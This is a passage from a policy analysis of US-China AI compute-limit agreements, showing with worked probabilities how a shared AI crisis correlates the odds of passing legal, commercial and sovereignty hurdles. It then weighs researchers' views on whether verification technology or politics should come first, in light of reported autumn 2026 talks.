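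A more serious mistake is to multiply the chances as if they were independent. Lawmakers, companies and governments respond to the same events. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI crisis frightening enough to raise the chances of passing the legal, commercial and sovereignty tests from 0.3 each to 0.9 each.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance of passing each of the three tests | Chance of passing all three |
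|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| No crisis | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 |

The true chance of passing all three is 0.3 × 0.729 + 0.7 × 0.027, or about 0.24. An analyst who ignored the connection would average each chance, getting 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and cube that to get 0.11, which is less than half the right answer.

More than 90% of the 0.24 comes from the crisis, so technical research matters mainly if a crisis comes. Research that raises the checks' chance of working from 0.2 to 0.8 before the crisis arrives would raise the agreement's overall chance from about 5% to about 19%. Without a crisis, the same research would add less than two percentage points, because politics would almost always stop the agreement.

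A crisis could also make things worse. If one country's AI system damaged the other's power grid, the victim might be unwilling to share its training schedule. If half of all crises lowered the three chances to 0.1 instead of raising them, the chance of passing all three would fall to about 0.13. The analyst who assumed independence would multiply the averages and get 0.05, which is again too pessimistic.

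### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about which barrier to address first, partly because they have different circumstances in mind. Events in autumn 2026 provide a limited test of three positions.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the most cautious claim, that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may constrain agreements before technical limits do. The talks between Washington and Beijing support this claim for sovereignty. As far as anyone has reported, neither side proposed a compute limit, so the talks never got far enough for a weak sensor or an unfinished chip to stop them. The talks are not evidence about the legal and commercial frictions, because an exchange of views needs no new statute and costs Nvidia nothing.

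According to Scher and Thiergart, governments with enough political will could use greater access to make up for missing technology. The dialogue did not test this, because neither government showed that much will. The alert channel is a smaller test of a related idea, that governments move quickly once their leaders agree and there are no technical obstacles. Exchanging telephone numbers and appointing duty officers requires no research, yet the channel was not working nearly two months after the governments agreed on it. That is not long by diplomatic standards, but it is twice as long as Colossus 2 would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Anyone who plans to send inspectors after a crisis should probably arrange visas, training and procedures before it.

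Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy now can widen what is politically possible by making later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security. Trump's remarks suggest a limit to this approach. Equipment that protects secrets would help with a president who is reluctant to open up American AI, but would do little to persuade one who thinks the winner takes everything. There is also no public sign that verification research influenced the autumn talks. Bessent's plan to share methods of testing models is somewhat more encouraging, since it could bring together engineers from both countries who might later design checks that both sides trust.

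Fist and colleagues want the US government to accelerate verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, which they expect to buy time and give Washington more leverage. These aims conflict to some extent, because a larger lead gives Washington less reason to offer a deal, though it may give China more reason to want one. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and The Straits Times reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

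For an agreement like Daley's, those who put politics first are right about the present, since no sensor would have changed what the two presidents signed in 2026. The technical research is still worth doing now, because it takes years and a crisis might create a political opening that lasts only months. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, that research would have to focus mainly on finding small hidden clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that progress there may be harder than on the other technical problems.
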